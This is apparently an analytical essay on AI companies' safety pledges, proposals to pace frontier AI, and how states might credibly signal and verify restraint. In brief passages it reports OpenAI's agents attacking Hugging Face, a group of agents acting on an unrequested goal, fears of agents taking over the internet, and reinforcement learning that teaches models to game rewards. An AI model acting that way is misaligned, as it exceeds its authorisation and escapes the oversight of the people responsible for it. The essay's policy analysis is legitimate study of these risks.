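In July 2023 seven American companies made eight promises to the White House, including to test their models for dangerous abilities before release, protect them from theft and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Nine more companies had joined by the following summer. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed rubric to score all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI did best, with 83 percent, but the average was a little over half. For protecting model parameters from theft, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. These scores partly reflect secrecy, because a company that guarded its models well but didn't disclose it would also have scored zero.

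At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including the Chinese company Zhipu, made a more demanding promise. They agreed to publish safety frameworks that defined intolerable risks, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below that level. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 of these frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best parts of every framework would have scored only 52 percent.

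The Future of Life Institute asks outside experts to grade companies for its *AI Safety Index*. In December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, Meta and three Chinese companies got a D or D−. No company got higher than a D for its plans to control AI that is smarter than people.

Grades like these depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. In August 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, looked more closely at one company when it investigated how OpenAI's agents had come to attack Hugging Face. Such an investigation can find things that no company would put in a framework, but METR examined a single episode and did not grade the industry.

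### How one company dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and based it on AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic accepted that it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind.

Even in that version, Anthropic made an exception: it might loosen its limits in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it threatened imminent catastrophe. In October 2024 the company widened the exception to cover any developer that passed a dangerous threshold without adequate safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that it would add little to the total risk, but it would have to admit how dangerous AI had become and urge the US government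 to act. OpenAI adopted a similar exception in its framework in April 2025.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did affect how the company released its models. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people make biological weapons, so it released the model with stricter safeguards. But only days earlier, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had narrowed those safeguards by dropping the requirement that the company be able to stop theft by employees with access to the systems that handle a model's parameters.

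Anthropic dropped the promise to pause on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is Fauchet's argument against voluntary limits. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Firstpost, the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

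Anthropic now promises to publish a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, some of which outsiders will review. According to TIME's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), it also promises to match or exceed its rivals' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders think both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has an appendix of commitments about competitors. So Anthropic has not promised to hold back if its rivals don't, unless it is ahead of them.

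Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gave the company some credit for openly withdrawing its commitment to unilateral restraint instead of quietly breaking it later. But the withdrawal is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's Seoul promise. Anthropic gave up the commitment because of the drawbacks it expected, before the policy had ever forced it to stop training, and a government could do the same.

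### The call for a slowdown

Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September 2026. Days earlier, an Anthropic employee had quit over safety concerns, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Progress had accelerated since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown that a large group of agents could work together on something nobody had asked them to do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over the internet.

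He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. By 2026 he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

Amodei wanted AI companies to give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limit the rate of unchecked progress, while their governments tried to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He did not ask anyone to stop training models. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access but made the rest conditional on what others did. According to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Altman and Musk both responded favourably, but neither agreed to slow down by a particular amount.

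Anthropic had already explained why it would not be the first to pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) repeats the company's view that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider discussion that was needed.

### The antitrust problem

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree on prices or on limits to what they produce. If models improve more slowly while the subscription price stays the same, customers get less for their money.

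A company that decides by itself to slow down does not break this law, even if its rivals do the same. Companies may also jointly ask Congress to regulate them. The subscribers therefore need to show that the executives agreed with each other to slow down, and public statements of support do not prove that.

A real agreement between AI companies to slow down would be much riskier under antitrust law, even if its purpose was safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court did not accept this as a reason to suppress competition.

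Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety limits, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Without an exemption or guidance, companies can safely make separate promises that each can drop, or ask the government to impose a limit. Antitrust law therefore discourages mutual agreements to hold back, the kind of restraint that companies are most likely to keep. It does not stop governments from making such agreements with each other.

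### A limit based on perplexity

Any agreement would have to specify what the companies were limiting. When OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed common limits on 22 November, he suggested basing them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If a model always gives the correct next piece of text a one-in-four chance, its perplexity is 4, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called loss, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next.

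OpenAI published figures that it had measured on its own code. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and more recent models below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that the models gave to the correct answer rose from about 37 percent to more than 45 percent.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures would help competitors see where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it.

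On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, supported Pachocki's proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted evolving limits on how far superintelligence could exceed human ability, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they wrote they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

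Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh, because a ceiling on perplexity could delay a model even if developers later raised the ceiling. But Pachocki did not say who would judge whether a company had kept to the limit or had good enough safeguards.

Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but he thought loss had three weaknesses as the basis for a limit.

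One is that loss measures a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text, and misses what it gains from reinforcement learning afterwards. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures for several OpenAI models, along with their scores on a general index of capability:

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
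| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models, meaning it was the best at predicting text, but o3 was the most capable. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3.

Companies can also change a model's measured perplexity without making the model safer, for example by altering the training data or the format of the test. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it would assign that text zero probability, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this manipulation but might miss a subtler one.

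Kaplan still worries that a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous than the pretraining it replaced because it can teach models to game their rewards.

Models could keep improving under a perplexity limit. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight models with the same perplexity and found that their capabilities rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (plausible range 35 to 75 percent). If the same holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a perplexity limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. That would still be a much bigger slowdown than any company has tried.

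Larsen and colleagues support a limit despite its flaws. They would also restrict research into better training methods, so that companies could not save up discoveries to use once the limit ended.

Kaplan would combine several measures, including a model's general capability, how well it can evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic had already begun to report some related figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, such as how much of its research AI does and how it divides up its computing power. Several measures would give a fuller picture than loss, but companies would have more to argue about when one measure showed danger and another did not.

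### What companies had actually slowed by December

Anthropic had gone furthest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published the same day as OpenAI's proposal, Amodei (2026) announced several steps the company was taking alone. It had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that Anthropic had also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety projects. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*, Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if safety work was not going well enough.

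The delay applies to pretraining, not to all of Anthropic's research (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January*, 2026). The company can keep selling and improving its existing models and use its chips for other work in the meantime. But if its models' loss is falling as fast as OpenAI's, the six-week delay gave up a reduction in loss of about 0.018, which would have taken nearly ten months at the rate before 2026.

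Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei wants a law that would make every company wait 60 to 90 days, a difference Reuters noted in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026). Anthropic's voluntary wait is less than a quarter as long, which gives a rough idea of how much a voluntary limit shrinks when rivals have not accepted it.

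No similar delay at OpenAI, Google or SpaceXAI had become public by early December. OpenAI had published its perplexity figures and proposed a limit, but also released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

The Chinese company Moonshot limited the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, by removing material about cyberattacks from its training. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement and still released a model far better at hacking than its predecessor. The company published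 the model's parameters in November, so anyone with enough skill and computing power can now train the missing knowledge back in.

While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and both chose to withhold the details. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December after they had told the US government, does not name the algorithms or explain the methods. The companies gave up some scientific credit, but withholding the methods was also in their interest, because publishing them could have exposed their own systems and customers to attack. They did not stop developing the models they had used to find the weaknesses, and another developer with a similar model may find them too.

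### Whether limits protect the companies that propose them

Karpf accepts that Amodei's worries may be sincere but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when he asked everyone to slow down. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suspects a commercial motive, since a plan to spend billions on ever larger models can be hard to sell to investors. If all the leading companies trained fewer models, each could save money without losing customers to the others. Reuters reported that Anthropic's share price rose by about 8 percent in early trading when it announced its delay in November. Investors may have had other reasons to buy, but they evidently did not see the delay as a disaster.

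Some limits would bind the leading companies first. Suppose every developer agreed not to train a model with a loss below 0.76, on a test that allowed fair comparisons. A company already at 0.76 would have to stop improving its pretraining, while one at 0.90 could continue until it caught up. But a limit on how fast each company may improve would preserve the leader's advantage, because a company that was behind could not speed up to close the gap. Requirements to host evaluators and pay for audits would also favour large companies, unless small ones were exempt.

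Amodei's proposals for legislation are mixed evidence on whether Anthropic mainly wants to protect itself. A company with that aim would probably ask Congress to override stricter state laws and shield it from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei opposing both. He wants states to be free to go further in most areas, and companies to remain liable even if they comply with the new rules. But he also wants to maintain export controls, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors while American companies took more time over safety.

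The suspicion would be easier to dismiss if a company had kept to a limit while a less careful rival overtook it. Anthropic's original policy could have required it to do that, but the company removed the requirement before it was tested.

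## How a state can make its restraint believable

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because breaking it did the company little harm, and a rival will suspect that a government would do the same. A promise that requires no sacrifice is known as cheap talk, and it proves little about intentions. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI is an example, since neither Trump nor Xi had to give anything up to reach it. A costly signal is more convincing because it requires a sacrifice that an insincere government would be less willing to make.

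*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers a future in which American AI might become powerful enough to end a rival's existence as an independent country, which the paper calls "trampling" it. The United States would keep developing AI but promise never to use it this way. That promise would be particularly difficult to make believable, so the paper looks for signals that could convince rivals beforehand.

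Patell and Guest argue that reassuring an adversary is in the United States' own interest, because a rival that expects to be safe has less reason to start a preventive war. This is their reply to Americans who would object to reassuring an adversary at all. The United States would give up only the option of trampling others. It made similar choices at times during the Cold War, when it designed its nuclear forces more for stability than for winning a nuclear war.

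### Why such a promise is hard to believe

A promise of restraint is hard to believe partly because a penalty that matters to a country today may be trivial once it has overwhelming power. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Suppose the United States agreed to forfeit a trillion dollars if it trampled a rival. That is about 3 percent of its annual output now, but it would be 0.3 percent if AI made the economy ten times as large. Other countries' disapproval would also matter less to a government that no longer needed their trade or feared their armies.

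The other obstacle, which they call the type shift problem, is that leaders and their aims change. The next president may want different things, and the same president may become more ambitious once domination is within reach. A rival can't learn much from how American leaders have behaved, because none has had this much power.

Some evidence suggests that foreigners already worry about American consistency. University of Oxford's *America’s deep political divisions eroding trust, new study finds* describes research by Lauren Sukin and Helen Webley-Brown, who found that political polarisation in the United States weakens confidence in its commitments abroad, including its nuclear guarantees, whichever party is in power. The research draws on surveys in several countries, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *New cross-national survey data*. A promise not to harm a rival would presumably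 be at least as hard to believe as these promises to defend allies.

### Four kinds of costly signal

In the 1990s the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways for a government to show that it means what it says. It can sink costs, by doing something expensive now, or it can tie its hands, by arranging to suffer later if it breaks its word (Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*). Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that these two differ in both when the government pays and whether the payment depends on what it does. That leaves room for two more:

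| | The state pays whatever it does | What the state pays depends on whether it keeps its word |
|---|---|---|
| **It pays now** | Sunk cost | Reducible cost |
| **It pays later** | Instalment cost | Tied hands |

If the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an instalment cost. A public promise ties a leader's hands if voters will punish the leader for breaking it. A reducible cost is one that the state takes on up front but can recover later, depending on what it does. In Quek's example, a government builds bomb shelters to show that it is willing to fight, and gets some of the value back in saved lives if it does fight. In Patell and Guest's version, the state recovers the cost by not attacking.

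Experiments suggest that people respond to such signals. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, by Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, surveyed members of the Israeli parliament and found that both sunk costs and tied hands affected how they judged a country's resolve. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of signal increased credibility when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when it was low.

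But these experiments were about threats, and sunk costs work much less well for promises of restraint. A government that cares deeply about a disputed territory will usually spend more to make its threat believable than a government that is bluffing. With promises of restraint, an insincere government has more to gain from being believed than a sincere one.

To see why, suppose that dominating its rival is worth 100 to an aggressive state and nothing to a restrained one, and that each side would lose 20 in a preventive war. These numbers, and those in the examples below, are only illustrative. A restrained state would give up as much as 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive state would give up as much as 120, because avoiding the war would also let it dominate its rival later. So any sacrifice large enough to deter the aggressive state would be far more than the restrained one would accept.

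Instalment costs fail for the same reason, since a state that incurs them every year regardless of its conduct has no more reason to behave well. To prove its restraint, a state must therefore accept a cost that depends on how it uses its power.

### What a penalty can and can't prove

Patell and Guest analyse tied hands with a game in which the United States knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but its rival does not. The United States first decides whether to accept a penalty that applies only if it later uses a decisive advantage against the rival. The rival then decides whether to attack, which lowers each side's payoff by 20. If the rival doesn't attack, the United States gains the advantage and chooses whether to use it.

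An aggressive United States would still come out 40 ahead by trampling its rival if the penalty were 60, but it would gain nothing if the penalty were 100 or more. At that higher penalty, the rival can safely leave the United States alone, even without knowing whether it is aggressive.

However, the rival still can't tell a restrained state from an aggressive one by seeing which accepts the penalty. Suppose that only restrained states accepted it. The rival would then trust every state that accepted and attack every state that refused. An aggressive state that refused would lose 20 in the war. If it accepted, the rival would leave it alone. It could later trample the rival, but even doing nothing is worth 0, which is better than losing 20. The aggressive state would therefore accept too, which contradicts the assumption.

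The result changes if an aggressive state is afraid to leave its advantage unused, perhaps because it expects its rival to catch up and become dangerous. Suppose it considers holding back as bad as losing 20, and the penalty for trampling its rival is 120. If it accepts the penalty, it gets −20 whether it tramples its rival (100 − 120) or holds back. Refusing and fighting a war now also gets it −20, so it gains nothing by accepting. If the penalty or the fear were any smaller, accepting would be better than war, and it would accept. Accepting the penalty can therefore prove that a state is restrained only if the penalty is at least 120 and an aggressive state would consider holding back at least as bad as losing 20.

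I don't think proof of the state's type would be worth having. If the aim is peace, a penalty large enough to control an aggressive government is more useful than a test that exposes one. In the version where the penalty reveals the state's type, the aggressive state refuses it and the rival attacks. There is no war in the version where both types accept the penalty, although the rival doesn't learn which type it faces.

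A penalty that large is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if breaking it seemed to benefit the country. Foreign governments could do little to a country that already dominated them. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, because a country might prefer being rich and admired to ruling over people who hate it, but they doubt this would be enough by itself.

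### Why a rival's doubts help

So far the rival has been certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, but a real government would have doubts. If the rival would lose 100 by being trampled and 20 by fighting, it will fight only if it thinks the chance of being trampled is more than 20 percent.

The United States would trample China only if a decisive advantage is possible, the United States gets one, and American leaders want to use it. Suppose Chinese leaders put these chances at 60, 70 and 60 percent, each assuming that the previous conditions hold. The overall chance is then about 25 percent, which is high enough to justify an attack. If American signals lowered the last figure to 45 percent, the overall chance would fall to about 19 percent and China would not attack, even though its leaders would still think the United States quite likely to abuse a decisive advantage.

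This makes partial reassurance much more valuable than it seems. It may not have to last forever either, since a rival that expects to catch up in ten years mainly needs to feel safe until then.

The same calculation shows how a change of leaders could matter. Suppose a rival trusts the current president but thinks each of the next two elections has a 10 percent chance of bringing in an aggressive leader. The total risk is 19 percent, just low enough for the rival to keep the peace. At 12 percent per election, the risk is about 23 percent, and the rival attacks even though it trusts the present government completely. Patell and Guest use a similar calculation to argue that a possible change of leaders can undo even a signal that would otherwise work. A penalty big enough to stop an aggressive leader today should also stop one who takes office later, though, so the danger comes from the fact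 that most penalties would be smaller than this.

The 20 percent threshold depends heavily on how much the rival would lose by fighting. If a war would probably turn nuclear and the rival would lose 80, it would have to be more than 80 percent sure of being trampled before it attacked. But it might lose only 2 from secret sabotage. If the sabotage worked, it would be worthwhile whenever the chance of being trampled was above 2 percent, and no realistic signal is likely to reassure a rival that much. The United States may therefore be able to prevent a war by showing restraint, but it should still expect hackers to try to sabotage its data centres.

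### What the United States could do now

Diplomacy is the easiest first step. American officials could regularly tell a rival how they intend to use AI, and emphasise uses that would benefit both countries, such as curing diseases. Mazarr would combine a pledge not to attack AI programmes with joint work on dangers both countries fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Regular meetings also let each new government renew its predecessor's assurances. But diplomats can speak only about present intentions, and the United States might not learn that its rival disbelieved its assurances until the rival attacked.

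Patell and Guest also suggest putting respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers describe how their AI should behave. The United States would then be telling its AI systems to follow a rule it has already publicly accepted in the UN Charter. But developers can't reliably make a model follow its specification. Anyone with the model's parameters can also cheaply train it to stop refusing requests, and the armed forces could use a different model from the one the public sees.

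Private companies currently write these specifications, but rivals may not distinguish sharply between American companies and the American state. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers repeatedly linked the company's abilities to American power. Beijing might therefore take a little reassurance from a company's promise, but might also blame Washington for a company's actions.

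In a much stronger version, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, American AI would be unable to help trample anyone, either because it lacked the necessary abilities or because it would refuse to use them whoever gave the order. Refusing to design weapons would not be enough, because ordinary scientific research might produce something people could turn into a weapon. The AI would also have to refuse to help build a successor without the same limits.

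Even if this were possible, it could make AI less safe. People need to be able to correct an AI system whose goals turn out to be wrong, but a guarantee like this works only if nobody can change the system. If the developers had made a mistake, their successors could not fix it. Someone could also use the same technique to make an AI permanently loyal to a dictator.

The remaining practical measures would change American institutions. A president could appoint officials known for respecting other countries' sovereignty, although they might leave or change their minds. Congress could demand more say over the use of force. Presidents sometimes begin limited military action without asking Congress, report it within 48 hours and treat 60 days as the limit. The Trump administration said it did not need congressional approval for its 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear programme.

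Patell and Guest want Congress to require consultation before the United States uses force against another state. A president who then ignored Congress would probably face more trouble at home. They warn that the wording would matter a great deal. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces that lasted, or was likely to last, more than a week. That definition might not have covered an AI system disabling another country's defences in an afternoon with no soldiers taking part.

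Secret operations are another gap. A president normally has to tell the congressional intelligence committees about a covert action before it starts, but can choose to tell only eight senior members of Congress or, in some cases, report the action afterwards "in a timely fashion". Congress could replace that phrase with a deadline. It could also end the Pentagon's practice of telling only a handful of people in Congress about some of its most secret weapons, at least for those developed with AI.

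However, new rules about AI weapons might alarm a rival rather than reassure it, because the rival could take them as evidence that the weapons were nearly ready. Congress might also approve an attack, and a later Congress could repeal the rules. As with domestic AI laws, such rules would be less reassuring from China, whose leaders answer to no independent legislature.

Patell and Guest think that several of these measures together might reassure a rival enough, though none would do so alone. They add that a country's past restraint makes its promises more believable. Five days after the date on their paper, the United States went to war with Iran, which probably made its own promises less believable.

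### Escrow, defensive weapons and automatic penalties

Some proposals, though more speculative, are meant to create the large penalty that public opinion can't provide. Patell and Guest admit that these proposals would take away an important part of American sovereignty and that the United States is very unlikely to accept them today.

The United States could place something valuable in escrow with a third party, who would return it only if the country kept its promise. This is a reducible cost, and its advantage over a public promise is that the United States has already handed over what it would lose. But if the third party returned a deposit of money after ten years, an aggressive government could wait until then. Patell and Guest's best answer is to deposit AI chips permanently in another country. American companies could keep using the chips over the internet, and the host could seize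 or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival.

It is hard to say how many chips would be enough. Losing most of the country's supply might be a serious penalty, but Congress would hardly send that many abroad. A number that Congress would accept might be too small to stop an aggressive president, particularly once AI had made the country much richer. A government powerful enough to overpower China could also probably take its chips back from the host. It would have to attack China and seize the chips at the same time, before the host destroyed them, which makes the attack harder but perhaps not hard enough to prevent it.

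A state could also build weapons that work only in defence, which the engineer Eric Drexler called active shields in 1987. Such a weapon could fire only after confirming that an enemy had attacked. Rivals would need to verify that nobody could remove this limit, and that the United States wasn't keeping enough ordinary weapons to attack with instead. The weapon would also need to be very hard to fool, because an aggressive government might fake an attack on itself to unlock its weapons, and an enemy might hide a real attack to keep them locked.

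A simpler limit is easier to check. Patell and Guest mention a Minuteman III, an American nuclear missile, that would disable itself if it entered a rival's airspace. The limit would depend only on the missile's location. But a country that fitted this limit to all its missiles could not use them to retaliate against that rival, so it would give up its nuclear deterrent. Geographical limits make more sense for new weapons that a country doesn't need for retaliation.

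The United States could also arrange to punish itself automatically. If sensors detected that it had struck first, a switch might cut the power to its most important military data centres. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a partly automatic penalty. If a participant complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025. Russia and China refused to accept that the sanctions were back in force, which shows that even an automatic penalty may need other countries to carry it out.

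A switch wired to a data centre would avoid that problem but could go off by mistake, or because an enemy forged evidence of an American attack. If the penalty is 100 and there is a 2 percent chance of a false alarm each year, the expected loss over ten years would be about 18, nearly as much as the loss from the preventive war the arrangement was meant to prevent. The United States could reduce this risk by letting officials cancel the penalty, but then a president who had really attacked someone could cancel it too. The United States might also build new data centres without a switch.

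Once a country shows it can bind itself, rivals could demand more promises, including some that it would be unwise to make. Patell and Guest suggest concentrating on methods that are useful only for reasonable demands, such as respect for sovereignty, but most of the methods above would enforce almost any promise. For example, a deposit of chips could guarantee that the United States would not invade China, or that it would stop selling weapons to Taiwan.

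### Starting with small steps

An older theory, graduated reciprocation (GRIT), starts from much smaller commitments. The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed it, and McNamara thinks the European Union might try it in AI. In Osgood's version, a country announces each step in advance, explains that it is part of a policy of reducing tension, and invites a response. The country keeps going for a considerable time even if its rival doesn't respond immediately, but it takes no step that would leave it unable to retaliate against an attack.

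In June 1963 President Kennedy tried something similar when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't. The treaty banning such tests followed within two months. But the superpowers had already agreed to hold talks in Moscow, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both of them the previous autumn, so it is hard to know how much the announcement achieved. The nuclear withdrawals of 1991 are perhaps a better example, since Gorbachev answered Bush's announcement with his own within days.

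Psychologists tested GRIT in the laboratory in the 1970s and generally found that it made opponents more cooperative. In one experiment, Lindskold and Collins (1978), in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, had 32 groups and 32 individuals play 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a programmed opponent. The GRIT opponent stated its general intentions, announced its moves and sometimes retaliated when the players exploited it. Another used its announcements to deceive them. Experiments like this can show how people respond to sincere gestures, but a government also has to decide whether a gesture is sincere.

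*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) explains how a gesture can prove sincerity. Reassurance works if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. The gesture therefore has to be large enough that an untrustworthy state won't make it as a trick, but small enough that a trustworthy state won't be afraid to make it.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested this theory by having 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, play a two-round game. In the second round, a benign player earned $1 if both players cooperated and 67 cents for exploiting a partner who cooperated. A hostile player earned 67 cents if both cooperated and $1 for exploiting its partner. Either type earned 33 cents if both defected and nothing if its partner exploited it. The first round had the same structure, but its payoffs ranged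 from one-fifth to twice the size of those in the second.

A hostile player who cooperates in the first round gives up 33 cents per unit of that round's size. This may let it exploit a trusting partner in the second round and earn 67 cents per unit more than if both defected. If there is a one-in-three chance that the partner is benign, the gain averages about 22 cents per unit, so the first round must be at least two-thirds the size of the second to discourage this deception. By a similar calculation, a benign player will risk cooperating as long as the first round is no more than twice the size of the second.

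If the partner has only a one in ten chance of being benign, the first round has to be 20 to 25 percent as large as the second. So distrustful states should start with smaller steps, but they have much less room for error.

Yoder and Haynes found that medium-sized first rounds did lead to the most cooperation between benign players. When the first round was a fifth the size of the second, benign players made fewer than 60 percent of the first round's cooperative moves, so cooperation was weak evidence of good intentions. That share rose to nearly 85 percent when the first round was twice the size of the second. But trust grew much less than the theory predicts. When players started with little trust, 60 to 80 percent of benign pairs ended in conflict, even with medium-sized first rounds.

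The result suggests that two governments that both want restraint could make sensible gestures and still fail to convince each other. This is discouraging for Washington and Beijing, which start with little trust. However, the players were students playing for a dollar, while presidents have more advice and more time but also much more to lose.

AI makes it especially hard to find a gesture of the right size. If AI could let one state dominate the others, an aggressive state would make dozens of small gestures to get there. A gesture large enough to deter it, such as handing over most of its chips, would also frighten a restrained state. Small steps are more promising if AI brings a series of moderate advantages instead of a single decisive one, as Mazarr expects. Each side would then have something worth exploiting at every stage, and could learn from the other's decision not to exploit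 it.

Domestic reforms may be a safer way to begin. When Gorbachev released Soviet dissidents in the 1980s, Western trust in him grew without the reform making his country easier to attack. A law requiring the president to consult Congress before using AI in a first strike would have a similar advantage. It would do the United States little harm if China ignored it, but a president who wanted to strike first would strongly dislike it.

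*The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that both countries take the small step of telling each other where their major data centres are and how capable their unreleased AI systems have become. Sharing locations would prove little, since satellites can already find most large data centres, and a country that revealed a hidden one would give its rival a target. Honest reports about unreleased systems would be a stronger signal, because a government whose laboratory had automated most of its own research would have to admit this to the country most likely to sabotage that laboratory.

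## How restraint in AI could be checked

If the United States and China exchanged lists of their data centres, each could send inspectors to the sites on the other's list, but could not tell from the list whether any sites were missing.

A country checking a limit on AI has to establish that the systems it knows about stay within the limit and that there are no others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides each task in two. For declared work, inspectors need to confirm that a developer trained the model it describes and that the model passes any tests the agreement sets. To rule out undeclared work, they have to account for all the computing in known data centres and confirm that there are no secret data centres.

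Proving that something doesn't exist is much harder than proving that it does. As Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a country can prove that it has nuclear weapons by exploding one, but no demonstration would prove that it has none. For AI, counting chips helps, because AI needs them and the supply is limited. If a country has a million chips and inspectors can account for 950,000, at most 50,000 are being used in secret, though this limit holds only if the total is right.

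A government that wants to cheat will choose the method inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors would catch 90 percent of violations in declared data centres but only 30 percent in secret ones, the government will build a secret one and face a 30 percent chance of getting caught.

### Finding chips and data centres

New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre.

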